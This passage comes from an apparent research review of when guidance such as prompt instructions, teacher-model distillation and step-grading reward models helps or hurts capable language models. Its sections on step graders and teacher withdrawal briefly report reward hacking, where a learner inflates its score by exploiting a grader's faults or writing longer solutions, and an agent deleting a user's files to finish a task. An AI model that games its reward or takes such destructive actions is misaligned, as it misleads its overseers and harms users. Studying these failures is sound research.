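| Change to the prompt | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist instead of principles | +0.7 (−10.0 to +12.0) | −6.7 (−14.7 to +0.7) |
| Worked example added | +0.7 (−5.3 to +6.0) | +1.3 (−6.0 to +9.3) |

All four intervals include zero. By contrast, having any document raised success by 26.7 to 36.0 points for GPT-5.5 and by 18.0 to 26.0 points for DeepSeek V4-Flash, and all of those intervals are above zero.

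These results are evidence against any large effect of detail, but the study could reliably detect only differences of about 8 to 16 points, so it would probably have missed a loss as small as the one Khan found on gpt-5. It is also a weak test of the reversal, because the models were not experts at these tasks. Without a document, GPT-5.5 succeeded 31% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 26%, so both had much to gain from the instructions.

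The content of guidance may matter more than how closely it directs the model. *ClickSight* (Radmehr, Tran and colleagues, 2026) had models read logs of students' clicks in two teaching programs and describe the students' strategies. Extra instructions from experts did not significantly improve either of the two open models tested. But in a chemistry simulation, telling the models how often each student had done certain things raised the share of fully satisfactory judgements from 45% to 70% for one model and from 57% to 70% for the other. Asking the stronger GPT-5 to reason step by step brought no overall gain. Splitting the job into four stages, from finding evidence to writing the description, raised its score in the chemistry simulation from about 70% to 73.5%, so structure can still help a strong model.

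These studies provide good evidence that guidance becomes less useful as models improve. The evidence that it becomes harmful is weaker, and comes mostly from giving worked examples to fairly small models solving mathematics problems.

### Overload or obedience

Cognitive load theory attributes the reversal in people to the limits of working memory. A model has no close equivalent, since it can look back at the whole prompt while it writes, but long prompts might still distract it. In Wang, Liang and colleagues' tests, the damage grew with each added example, which fits that idea, but other results don't. A single example from GSM8K cut Mathstral's score by about 11 points, while 16 examples in Mathstral's own style left the score almost unchanged. When Cheng and colleagues replaced half the words in their examples with "XXX", the accuracy of strong models usually changed little.

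Pushkin and colleagues suspect that models lose accuracy when they have to imitate an unfamiliar style and format while solving a problem. This resembles an advanced student trying to reconcile two methods. But the explanation can't account for much of Khan's result, because the rules were only a few lines long and the errors came from their content.

Models do follow bad instructions. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave plans to three recent models for tasks in mathematics, programming, web search and tool use. Good plans raised the score in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Plausible but misleading plans lowered it in all 12, by 2.3 to 43.3 points. Models usually did worse when a good plan became misleading partway through than when it stopped at that point, which suggests that they kept following the plan.

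Greater ability didn't reliably protect models from bad plans. On a shopping task, misleading plans lowered the scores of three Qwen models of increasing size by 5.6, 9.8 and 11.4 points. The loss also grew as a share of the unaided score, from 27% to 40%. Training a small model to solve competition problems despite misleading plans cut its loss from 20.0 to 6.7 points. But good plans, which raised its score by 13.3 points before the training, lowered it by 3.3 afterward. The model seems to have learned to disregard plans in general rather than to tell good ones from bad.

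Khan's result could occur even if stronger models aren't more literal, though. By Khan's count, the rules removed five errors of misreading or irrelevant knowledge on gpt-4o and introduced two by making the model too literal or too restricted. On gpt-5, they introduced three and had no errors of the first kind left to remove. The rules did about as much harm on gpt-5 as on gpt-4o, but they no longer helped. The same could happen with any fixed set of instructions that guards against mistakes a better model no longer makes, even if their writer knows the subject well.

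## Learners trained to copy a teacher's moves: Go and language-model agents

Instructions in a prompt affect only the answer that follows, but training a model to copy a teacher's choices also changes how it behaves on later tasks. Researchers saw in the board game Go how such training can hold a learner back, years before they studied this in language-model agents.

### Human games and self-play in Go

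In 2017, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI company, trained two neural networks of the same design to play Go. One learned to predict expert moves from a collection of human games. The other, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and learned by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that the human-trained network played better at first and predicted expert moves more accurately, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours.

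After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was also stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Lee had started from human games and trained for several months. At 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero beat it 100 games to 0.

A network trained to agree with experts is penalised for any move they would not have chosen, even a better one. AlphaGo Zero found such moves. About 47 hours into training, the corner sequence it played most often was one that human professionals also use, but later it more often played a variation that was new to Go.

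A program that started from human games could still surpass human players if it also learned from winning and losing. AlphaGo Master used human games and some hand-designed inputs, but otherwise learned in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. It beat top professionals 60–0 online. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, then beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. The hand-designed inputs may also have affected that result, so it doesn't show how much learning from human moves weakened AlphaGo Master.

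AlphaGo Zero had a detailed teacher, even though Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute its power to being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Before each move, a search procedure used the network to explore possible continuations, and the network then trained to match the moves the search favoured. The search usually chose much better moves than the network did alone. In the final version, the network alone was rated 3,055 on the Elo scale, and 5,185 with the search. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about 75% of games.

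The teacher was a search that relied on the learner's own network, so unlike a fixed teacher, it improved whenever the network did, and the learner never caught up. Supervising every move was still useful after 29 million games.

### How a teacher scores every token

Language-model agents often learn from a fixed teacher through on-policy distillation, which Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RetireOPD*, describe as a standard stage of training. The learner attempts a task, and a teacher model then scores every token the learner wrote. "On-policy" means that the attempts are the learner's own. The score of a token is

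log(teacher's probability of the token) − log(learner's probability of the token),

where each probability is the model's chance of writing that token next, given everything before it.

Suppose an agent in a simulated kitchen has to put a clean lettuce on the counter and is holding a dirty one at the sink. The agent gives the word "clean" a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, so writing "clean" scores log(0.6/0.2), or about +1.1. The agent gives "move" a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, so writing "move" scores log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

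These scores are most useful when nearly every attempt fails. In *Guide, Then Let Go*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on text simulations of household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld). One learner, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, succeeded at 0.26% of the shopping tasks before training. At that rate, only about 2% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success, and the model would learn nothing from the outcome reward in the other groups. The teacher scores every token, even in failed attempts.

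The same scores can discourage a learner from using a better move than its teacher's. Suppose four of the eight attempts in a group succeed, giving each success a reward score of +1. The successful attempts use a shortcut that the learner now chooses with probability 0.8 but the teacher would choose with probability 0.05, so the teacher's score for the shortcut is about −2.8. If both scores count equally, the total is −1.8, and training discourages the shortcut even though it led to success. Reducing the teacher's score to a hundredth of that weight raises the total to +0.97, so training encourages the shortcut.

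### One teacher and eight learners

Huang and colleagues measured when the teacher's scores stop helping. Their teacher was a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had already trained on the household tasks. The learners were eight versions of a model twice that size, ranging from weak to strong. Each version trained for 15 more rounds in two ways, once with the outcome reward alone and once with the teacher's scores as well. The last column of the table shows how much better or worse each version did with the teacher's scores than without them.

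| Version of the learner | Teacher-learner gap before the 15 rounds (points) | Gain from teaching (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First (weakest) | +41.3 | +14.1 |
| Second | +31.7 | +6.0 |
| Third | +19.0 | +5.2 |
| Fourth | +14.3 | +3.4 |
| Fifth | +9.6 | +2.2 |
| Sixth | −0.8 | −3.0 |
| Seventh | −4.0 | −11.7 |
| Eighth (strongest) | −9.9 | −20.8 |

This is a full reversal. Between the fifth and sixth versions, the gap falls by 10.4 points and the gain by 5.2, or half a point for each point of gap. On a straight line between the two versions, the gain reaches zero when the learner is still 5.2 points behind its teacher.

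That crossing point is a rough estimate. In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues based each success rate on 384 attempts. If they did so here too, the difference between two success rates near 50% would have a standard error of about 3.6 points from chance alone, before allowing for differences between training runs. The changes of +2.2 and −3.0 could both be noise, so the true crossing could easily be at equality or somewhat further from it on either side.

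The overall trend is much firmer. If the gains were unrelated to the gaps, all eight would fall into perfect order only once in 40,320 times, and the largest effects at both ends are well beyond the likely testing error. But the trend comes from one simulated household with one teacher, so it can't show that other tasks have the same crossing point or slope.

It also can't show that the harm depends on the gap itself. With a single teacher, the gap shrinks only when the learner improves, so the table would look the same if the harm depended only on the learner's ability. Separating the two explanations would take teachers of different strengths.

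The learner without a teacher was still improving, so part of the 20.8-point difference in the last row may be progress that the learner with a teacher missed, rather than a drop in its score.

### Withdrawing the teacher as the learner catches up

Huang and colleagues used this result to design a rule they call gap-adaptive teacher scheduling, or GATS. The learner trains on the outcome reward plus the teacher's scores, and the weight on the teacher's scores is

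max(1 − learner's recent success rate / teacher's success rate, 0).

The learner's success rate is averaged over the last five rounds of training. If the teacher succeeds 60% of the time, a learner at 15% gets a weight of 0.75, and a learner at 45% gets 0.25. Once the learner reaches 60%, training drops the teacher permanently and continues with the outcome reward alone. The rule is similar to the fading that teachers use with people, but it depends on the learner's results instead of a timetable.

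Because the teacher is needed only early on, it can be smaller than the learner. The table shows average success rates for three pairs of models after 150 rounds of training, measured over five tests, two of which use unfamiliar kinds of tasks or settings. The permanent teacher's scores have a weight of 1 throughout training.

| Teacher and learner (billions of parameters) | Teacher's own score | Reward alone | Reward and permanent teacher | Reward and withdrawn teacher |
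|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 7 | 40.89% | 52.97% | 39.11% | 64.84% |
| 1.5 and 14 | 40.89% | 61.93% | 40.94% | 66.30% |
| 3 and 7 | 50.78% | 52.97% | 51.20% | 64.74% |

With a permanent teacher, every learner's average finished within two points of the teacher's. This is close to the pure ceiling described earlier, although scores on some individual tests matched less closely. The table also provides some of the evidence missing from the eight-learner experiment, because it pairs the same 7-billion-parameter learner with two different teachers. That learner finished about 12 points lower with the weaker permanent teacher, so the teacher's level matters as well as the learner's.

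Permanent supervision from a weaker teacher can even make a learner worse. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model succeeded at 25.26% of the familiar science tasks, about twice the teacher's 12.76%. After training with the permanent teacher, it succeeded at only 17.45%. With the outcome reward alone it reached 51.56%, and with the adaptive rule 52.08%. Those last two results should be similar, because the rule ends the teacher's supervision almost immediately if the learner is already ahead.

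The 7-billion-parameter model's result on the same tasks is harder to explain. It started at 10.94%, less than two points behind the teacher, and finished at 48.44% with the adaptive rule and 38.02% with reward alone. In the eight-learner experiment, a teacher with such a small lead helped little or not at all. Either a weak teacher is more useful at the very start of training than that experiment suggests, or chance can make two training runs differ by several points.

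A comparison with fixed schedules suggests that luck plays a large part. For the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter pair, Huang and colleagues also reduced the teacher's weight linearly to zero over a set number of rounds. The averages here cover three tests, so the adaptive rule's figure differs from the one above.

| Rounds until the teacher's weight reaches zero | Average success | Success on science tasks |
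|---|---|---|
| 20 | 68.32% | 47.14% |
| 40 | 59.55% | 29.69% |
| 60 | 63.28% | 45.05% |
| 80 | 63.54% | 44.01% |
| Adaptive rule | 69.70% | 48.44% |

The 40-round schedule did about 15 points worse on science than both a shorter and a longer one, for no obvious reason. Each score averages three tests of the same trained model, so it does not show how much results vary between training runs. The adaptive rule's 1.4-point lead over the 20-round schedule is therefore not evidence that the rule produces better learners. The rule does save work, because Huang and colleagues had to try several schedules to find the 20-round one.

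### A higher level or a head start

An early teacher could let the learner reach a level it would never reach alone, or only help it sooner reach a level it would have reached anyway. Huang and colleagues stopped every run after 150 rounds, so their main results can't show which happened.

In a simpler setting, a teacher sped up early learning but gave no lasting advantage. *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah, 2025) trained small agents to defend a simulated computer network, with ten runs for each method. The best method rewarded the learner for giving a high probability to the teacher's recommended action, and phased out this reward early. These learners matched the teacher after about 20 practice episodes, while learners without a teacher took about 110. By about episode 180, the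 learners without a teacher had caught up with the guided ones.

Another method barred the learner from any action the teacher did not recommend. Scores were high at first but dropped when the restriction ended, which suggests the learner had relied on the teacher's choices without learning to make them itself. Bonus rewards for agreeing with the teacher made no noticeable difference to learning.

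A head start can still help when training takes a lot of compute. Huang and colleagues compared methods at equal total compute, including the compute used to train and run the teacher. For the 3- and 7-billion-parameter pair, models trained with a teacher that was later withdrawn scored 13 points higher on household tasks and shopping than models trained on reward alone, and 18 points higher on science.

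### Disagreement as a sign that the teacher should leave

The teacher's success rate is an indirect guide to when its advice stops being useful. Yu and colleagues also look at the advice itself. In their experiments, the teacher and learner are the same size, but only the teacher sees written tips about the tasks. The teacher first trains with the outcome reward until it can use the tips, and the learner then trains on both the reward and the teacher's scores.

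Every five rounds, the training program measures the average disagreement between the learner and the teacher. It withdraws the teacher when the disagreement stops shrinking and the learner's success rate is at least 90% of the teacher's. The teacher's scores always push the disagreement down, so if it stops shrinking, either the learner has little left to copy or the reward is pushing the learner away from the teacher about as hard as the teacher's scores are pulling it back.

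In one example, a learner has cooled a tomato in the fridge and has to put it in the microwave. It goes to the microwave and completes the task, but the teacher gives the move of going to the microwave a strongly negative score.

The table shows success rates on household tasks and shopping for three sizes of model. The permanent teacher stays throughout training.

| Task and model size (billions of parameters) | Teacher, with tips | Reward alone | Reward and permanent teacher | Reward and withdrawn teacher |
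|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household, 1.5 | 81.2% | 72.8% | 87.5% | 89.8% |
| Household, 3 | 79.7% | 75.0% | 82.8% | 93.8% |
| Household, 7 | 90.6% | 81.2% | 92.2% | 95.3% |
| Shopping, 1.5 | 67.9% | 56.8% | 69.9% | 75.8% |
| Shopping, 3 | 64.8% | 63.3% | 74.2% | 77.3% |
| Shopping, 7 | 78.9% | 72.6% | 81.2% | 84.4% |

Withdrawing the teacher gave the best result in all six rows, although the smallest lead, 2.3 points, amounts to only three of the 128 household tasks in the test. The results with a permanent teacher look quite different from those of Huang and colleagues, because here learners who kept the teacher always did better than learners with reward alone and always surpassed the teacher.

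Much of the difference probably comes from how much weight the teacher's scores get. Yu and colleagues gave them a weight of 0.01, compared with 1 for Huang and colleagues' permanent teacher. In the earlier shortcut example, lowering the weight that much is enough to turn a penalty for success into a reward. When Yu and colleagues raised the weight to 0.1, the learner improved faster at first but finished lower. The ceiling at the teacher's level therefore comes from strong, permanent imitation, and a lower weight can let the learner surpass the teacher.

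Withdrawing the teacher at all seems to matter more than exactly when. With the 3-billion-parameter model on household tasks, the full rule removed the teacher at round 60, and the model scored 93.8%. Variants of the rule that removed it between rounds 50 and 100 led to scores between 89.0% and 91.4%. When the teacher was kept, the model scored 82.8%. Yu and colleagues also tried bringing the teacher back at round 90 after withdrawing it at round 60, but the learner that continued alone finished with a higher score.

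### Fading on a timetable

*ATOD* (Tan, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses a schedule rather than a measurement to lower the weight on the teacher's scores steadily to a small minimum while raising the weight on the outcome reward. It also gives more weight to the parts of an attempt where the learner is unsure or disagrees with the teacher.

Unlike Huang and colleagues, they used teachers larger than the learners. A learner with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 70.62% over household tasks, shopping and answering questions with a search engine. Its teacher, more than six times as large, averaged 68.93%. The learner reached 67.73% when trained on the teacher's scores alone and 33.17% when trained on reward alone. Learners of all three sizes passed their teachers on household tasks and shopping, but none did on the search questions.

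Fixing the two weights instead of changing them lowered the average score on household tasks and shopping from 83.86% to 74.09%. Nearly two-thirds of that loss came from the smallest model's shopping score, which fell from 86.72% to 49.22%. The other five combinations of model and task lost about four points on average. The smallest model scored 85.16% on shopping with the teacher's scores alone, so its failure with fixed weights is unlikely to be due to too much teaching holding back a strong learner.

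A timetable that suits one teacher may not suit another. When Huang and colleagues tested this method with their own models, the stronger teacher raised the 7-billion-parameter learner's average from 52.97% to 61.20%. With the weaker teacher, that learner's average fell to 49.69%, and the 14-billion-parameter learner's fell further, from 61.93% to 47.66%. Tan and colleagues themselves caution that the method depends on a reasonably capable teacher.

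### When a better teacher gives bad advice

A teacher that is well ahead of the learner may still not help. *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) trained a small mathematics model with two teachers. Training went smoothly with a larger model from the same family, but with a much larger model that reasons in a different style, the learner's results collapsed within about 100 rounds and its answers kept getting longer.

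Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to the teacher's scores. A teacher with a different style gives almost every token the learner writes a very low probability, which produces large penalties. But a penalty only discourages the token the learner wrote, without indicating which of the many thousands of others it should try instead. Prakash and Buvanesh's beginner, which gained nothing from helpers that could solve most of its problems, may have had a similar difficulty.

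Their remedy is for the teacher to judge the learner's attempt and also supply the token it would write next at each point. The learner trains toward that token. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 25.7% on mathematics tests when it trained on the different-style teacher's scores, and 43.4% when it trained on reward alone. With both reward and the teacher's suggested tokens, it averaged 44.1% if the suggestions kept the same weight throughout and 45.6% if that weight faded during training. Fading made little difference here, while the learner was still far behind the teacher's 68.6%.

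Even a clear demonstration can mislead a learner that can't follow it through. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *When to Follow the Teacher*, prove this with a task that has two steps. The learner first chooses a safe or a difficult route, and then succeeds or fails. In one version of the task, the teacher succeeds 90% of the time on either route and takes the difficult one 90% of the time. The learner also succeeds 90% of the time on the safe route, but only 10% of the time on the difficult one, which it takes on 10% of attempts. Its overall success rate is

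0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%,

compared with the teacher's 90%.

Copying the teacher completely would raise the learner to 90%, but training changes it only gradually. The table shows how the learner does along the way, assuming both of its habits shift toward the teacher's at the same pace.

| Distance moved toward the teacher | Takes the difficult route | Succeeds on the difficult route | Overall success |
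|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 82% |
| One-tenth | 18% | 18% | 77% |
| Half | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Seven-eighths | 80% | 80% | 82% |
| All the way | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The learner starts to choose the difficult route before it can manage it, so its performance drops and doesn't return to its starting level until the learner has gone seven-eighths of the way. A small model may never get that far. Adding an outcome reward doesn't always prevent the drop. Sabbaghi and colleagues prove that for any fixed weight on the teacher's advice, there is a task of this kind in which a small step of training on both the advice and the reward makes the learner worse.

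They also tested whether following the teacher could lead the learner to wrong answers. They took 512 solutions, mostly to mathematics problems, from a learner with 1.7 billion parameters, found the point in each where a stronger teacher's predictions differed most from the learner's, and substituted the teacher's preferred token. The learner then finished the solution itself. The change turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.6% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.8%. Some of these changes may not be due to the teacher's token, since rewriting the rest of a solution can change its answer anyway, and the researchers report no control in which the learner restarted from its own token. But the results show no sign that the teacher's token helped on average.

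Their remedy is to measure how much each of the teacher's preferred moves would help or hurt this learner. The advantage of a move is the learner's chance of success if it makes the move and then continues on its own, minus its chance if it chooses for itself. In the example, the difficult route has an advantage of 0.10 − 0.82 = −0.72, and the safe route 0.90 − 0.82 = +0.08. Multiplying the teacher's preferences by these numbers makes training discourage the difficult route, even though the teacher favours it. The penalty shrinks as the learner gets better at that route.

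Testing every possible move would take a lot of computation, so the method estimates the advantages from the learner's ordinary attempts. When an attempt succeeds, training reinforces its moves, especially those the teacher also favours. When an attempt fails, training discourages its moves and promotes the teacher's alternatives. Sabbaghi and colleagues prove that the update can't lower the learner's expected reward if the step is small enough and the advantages are exact.

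This method can keep using the teacher. When the learner's probabilities match the teacher's, ordinary distillation gives no further training signal, but weighting by advantage can still strengthen the moves that work and weaken those that don't. Quite different kinds of training can also let learners surpass a teacher while still using its labels.

The method raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition to 35.0%, compared with about 32% for ordinary distillation and 22.3% for reward alone. Results elsewhere were less consistent, and ordinary distillation was slightly better on one of the programming tests. On a biology test of only 50 questions, a model's score fell from 36% to 32% when its teacher was a copy of itself with extra information, but rose to 44% with ordinary distillation.

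### What takes over from the teacher

The language-model learners in these experiments were all Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They worked in text simulations, with at most 50 turns in the household tasks and fewer in the others. Current agents are far more capable and work on longer, messier tasks, and nobody has shown that the same weights or withdrawal points would work for them.

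The learners also had a reliable outcome reward. The rules of Go determine who has won, and a program can check whether an agent has bought the right product or solved an equation. When Huang and colleagues or Yu and colleagues withdrew a teacher, the learner could still train on this reward. Sabbaghi and colleagues' method keeps the teacher but uses the same kind of reward to decide which of the teacher's advice to follow.

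When people can't reliably check the results, removing a weaker teacher would leave only a faulty measure of success to train on. A strong learner might then raise its score by exploiting the faults. Keeping the teacher throughout training would limit the learner's performance, but it might discourage some of this exploitation.

None of these experiments tested whether withdrawing the teacher affects safety. A teacher that would never delete a user's files gives a low score to any attempt to do so, even one that completes the task. Without the teacher, only the outcome reward can discourage deleting files, and a reward that checks only for task completion will not.

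## Models trained to grade each step of a mathematical solution

Unlike the teachers in on-policy distillation, a teacher that judges whether each step is correct can approve steps it would not have taken itself. A model trained to judge steps is called a process reward model, or step grader for short. Most research on step graders is about mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and people usually agree on what counts as a mistake.

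### How to build a step grader

A step grader learns from solutions whose steps are labelled. Lightman and colleagues paid people to label the steps. In one of their problems, a fraction equals 2/5 and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, and the goal is to find the numerator. The model's solution calls the numerator x, writes x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, and multiplies out to get 5x = 6x − 14, which makes the numerator 14. The labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative, and stopped at the first negative one. They could see the correct final answer but no worked solution.

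The labelers mostly saw wrong solutions that the latest version of the grader had rated highly. These were chosen because each contains a mistake the grader missed. In a simulation with smaller models, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as useful as choosing at random.

Human labels are expensive, so many developers estimate them. A model finishes the solution many times from each step, and a step gets a good label if it can lead to the right answer. Suppose the right answer is 14, but a solution contains the slip 5x = 6x − 7. Most continuations will end in 7, which counts against the step. But a step that can lead to the right answer isn't necessarily correct, as Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. If the model corrects the slip while finishing the solution, the slip may get a good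 label. A weak model can cause the opposite error by failing to reach the right answer from a correct step.

One use of a trained grader is to pick the best of many solutions to the same problem. Lightman and colleagues score a whole solution by multiplying the grader's probabilities that each step is correct. Five steps with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95 give a score of 0.89. If the last probability were 0.10, the score would be 0.09, so one step with a low probability gives the whole solution a low score.

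The other use is in reinforcement learning, where the scores serve as rewards and the learner is trained to increase them. A grader's mistakes do more damage here than in selection, where a mistake can lose one right answer, because training can teach the learner to repeat whatever the grader wrongly scored highly.

### The first comparisons

Uesato and colleagues tried both uses in 2022. Their 70-billion-parameter model wrote 96 solutions to each school arithmetic problem. They trained a step grader on 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake. They also trained an outcome grader, using only whether each solution's final answer was right. The table shows how the model did after training on human-written solutions, with different ways of choosing among its 96 attempts.

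| Way of choosing | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a bad step |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting (the most common answer) | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Step grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Both graders did much better than majority voting and performed about equally well. The same was true when they also supplied rewards for reinforcement learning, which reduced wrong answers to 12.7% with the outcome grader and 12.9% with the step grader.

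The outcome grader was trained only on final-answer labels, but it had apparently learned to judge individual steps. Its predictions after each step agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They caution that this may not hold outside mathematics, where a bad process can more easily produce a good result.

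In 2023, Lightman and colleagues used harder problems, a model based on GPT-4 and far more labels, and found a clearer advantage for step labels. Their step grader picked a correct solution to 78.2% of 500 competition-style problems. The outcome grader was only slightly better than majority voting, and the step grader's lead over both grew with the number of solutions to choose from. They also tested the methods on 234 questions from science and mathematics exams too recent to be in the model's training data. With 100 solutions to each question, the step grader was right on 72.9%, the outcome grader on 63.8% and majority voting on 61.3%.

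The two graders had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a fairer test. They used the large step grader in place of human labellers and trained small graders on identical solutions with different kinds of label. The graders trained on step labels did better for every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato and colleagues saw no such advantage because they had too few step labels.

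These results cover only the selection of solutions, because the model that wrote them never trained on the grader's scores. The labellers also knew the right answers, so the learner had not surpassed its human teachers in any useful sense.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on step graders

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried step graders early in the development of R1 and dropped them. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too slow to collect at scale. Finally, a model-based grader "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra resources. The paper adds that these failures don't prove the approach can't work. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how DeepSeek arrived at R1,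 also notes that the failed attempts were all from the early stages.

Steps are hard to label whatever the learner's ability, but reward hacking could get worse as the learner improves, because a more capable learner may find more of the grader's weaknesses. *Stop Summation* (2025) attributes reward hacking mainly to the common practice of adding up step scores. Suppose a learner can write five steps that score 0.9 each or ten that score 0.8 each. The sums are 4.5 and 8, so the learner gets a higher reward for writing more steps, even though each is slightly worse. The paper proposes using the lowest step score instead, which favours the shorter solution by 0.9 to 0.8.

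DeepSeek could do without step graders partly because its main models were large. In its early experiments, outcome rewards did not meaningfully improve models with 7 and 16 billion parameters on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, but they substantially improved models with 32 billion or more. Specialising in mathematics also helped, since a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model later reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME with outcome rewards, compared with 7.9% for the standard version.

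### Learners that judge steps better than the graders

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, asked whether models like R1 have any use for a separate step grader. They began by testing the models themselves as judges on ProcessBench, a benchmark of solutions to problems that range from school arithmetic to olympiads. The judge has to find the earliest wrong step in each solution or report that there is none. If it is right about a share a of the flawed solutions and a share b of the correct ones, its score is

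2ab / (a + b).

A judge that approves everything scores zero, because it finds none of the errors. On the arithmetic problems, R1 found the error in 84.1% of flawed solutions and approved 95.3% of correct ones, which gives it a score of 89.3. The table gives averages over four sets of problems.

| Model | Training | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Outcome rewards, no step labels | 83.7 |
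| DeepSeek-R1 | Outcome rewards, no step labels | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Step labels from models | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Step labels from models | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Lightman and colleagues' human labels | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Labels estimated by finishing solutions | 28.9 |

QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, outscored a step grader more than twice its size. The comparison favours the reasoning models in one respect, since they can generate long reasoning before giving a verdict, while the trained graders in the table output only scores.

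Feng and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on outcome rewards alone. The model got better at judging steps as it got better at solving problems, and the improvement in judging often came first.

A model can judge solutions to problems it cannot solve. By Feng and colleagues' counts, R1 judged 82% of solutions correctly when it could solve the problem and 69% when it could not. For Qwen2.5-32B, an older model without this kind of training, the figures were 73% and 31%. Some of each drop must come from solutions to the unsolved problems being harder to judge. R1's 69% is encouraging for anyone who hopes to supervise a stronger model, though these were solutions to known problems, and many contained fairly obvious mistakes.

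Feng and colleagues gave each judge its own solution to the problem as a reference, which helped the weakest judge but not the strongest. Qwen2.5-32B's score rose from 45.1 to 63.9, while QwQ-32B's slipped from 83.7 to 83.0 and R1's from 83.5 to 81.1. The two losses are small enough to be noise, so this looks like a partial reversal.

### Choosing among a strong model's answers

Feng and colleagues then used the 72-billion-parameter grader to choose among answers that QwQ-32B and R1 gave to problems from the AIME and from CNMO, a Chinese competition. They compared this method with majority voting and with having each model grade its own solutions. The table shows the percentage of problems answered correctly. Cells with four figures give results for 8, 16, 32 and 64 attempts.

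| Model and test | Single attempt | Majority voting | External grader | Own grading | At least one of 64 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, AIME 2024 | 73.3 | 80.0, 83.3, 86.7, 86.7 | 83.3, 83.3, 86.7, 86.7 | 83.3, 86.7, 90.0, 90.0 | 93.3 |
| QwQ, AIME 2025 | 66.7 | 76.7, 76.7, 76.7, 76.7 | 73.3, 73.3, 76.7, 76.7 | 76.7, 80.0, 80.0, 80.0 | 93.3 |
| QwQ, CNMO 2024 | 77.8 | 83.3, 83.3, 83.3, 83.3 | 76.7, 83.3, 83.3, 83.3 | 83.3, 88.9, 88.9, 83.3 | 94.4 |
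| R1, AIME 2024 | 80.0 | 80.0, 83.3, 86.7, 86.7 | 83.3, 83.3, 86.7, 86.7 | 83.3, 86.7, 86.7, 86.7 | 93.3 |
| R1, AIME 2025 | 63.3 | 76.7, 76.7, 76.7, 76.7 | 76.7, 76.7, 76.7, 76.7 | 76.7, 76.7, 83.3, 83.3 | 93.3 |
| R1, CNMO 2024 | 77.8 | 77.8, 83.3, 83.3, 83.3 | 77.8, 77.8, 77.8, 83.3 | 77.8, 83.3, 83.3, 83.3 | 88.9 |

In the 24 comparisons in Feng and colleagues' table, the external grader tied majority voting in 17, did worse in five and did better in two. Nearly all the differences amount to a single problem, so their conclusion that external graders often do worse than voting on strong models is too strong. The results better support the conclusion that the grader added nothing to voting, even though there was room to improve. On the 2025 AIME, both models solved 93.3% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts, but voting and the grader each selected a correct answer for only 76.7%.

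A grader can lose to majority voting and still be better than no grader, because voting is a good way to use many attempts. A grader does harm only if its choices are right less often than an attempt picked at random. The external grader did better than the single attempts in the table in 20 cases, equally well in three and worse in one. The exception, 76.7% for QwQ on CNMO, is probably a misprint, because the other scores in that row fit a test of 18 questions and 76.7% does not. This grader was about five points behind both models at judging steps, but it still improved their answers.

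The grader's advantage over voting does seem to fade as the models writing the solutions get stronger. Lightman and colleagues' grader beat voting by 11.6 points on the recent exams. Fan and colleagues tested graders on solutions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly weak model, and their best one beat voting by 5.5 points. With QwQ and R1, the advantage was about zero. The graders and tests differ too much to plot these results on one curve, but the results are consistent with a partial reversal. Voting also requires short answers that a program can match, so it can't replace a grader for proofs or reports.

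A model's own grading did better, winning 13 comparisons with majority voting and losing none. It was weakest on the problems that were hardest for the models. Feng and colleagues list 12 problems that QwQ rarely or never solved. Across 64 attempts at each, QwQ approved 174 of its own solutions, and six of those (3.4%) were correct, compared with 2.3% of all its attempts.

### Step scores as rewards

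Training the same learner on outcome rewards, with and without step scores as additional rewards, tests whether the step scores do harm. Two papers from 2026 include this comparison, and both propose ways to limit how much reward the learner can gain from high step scores.

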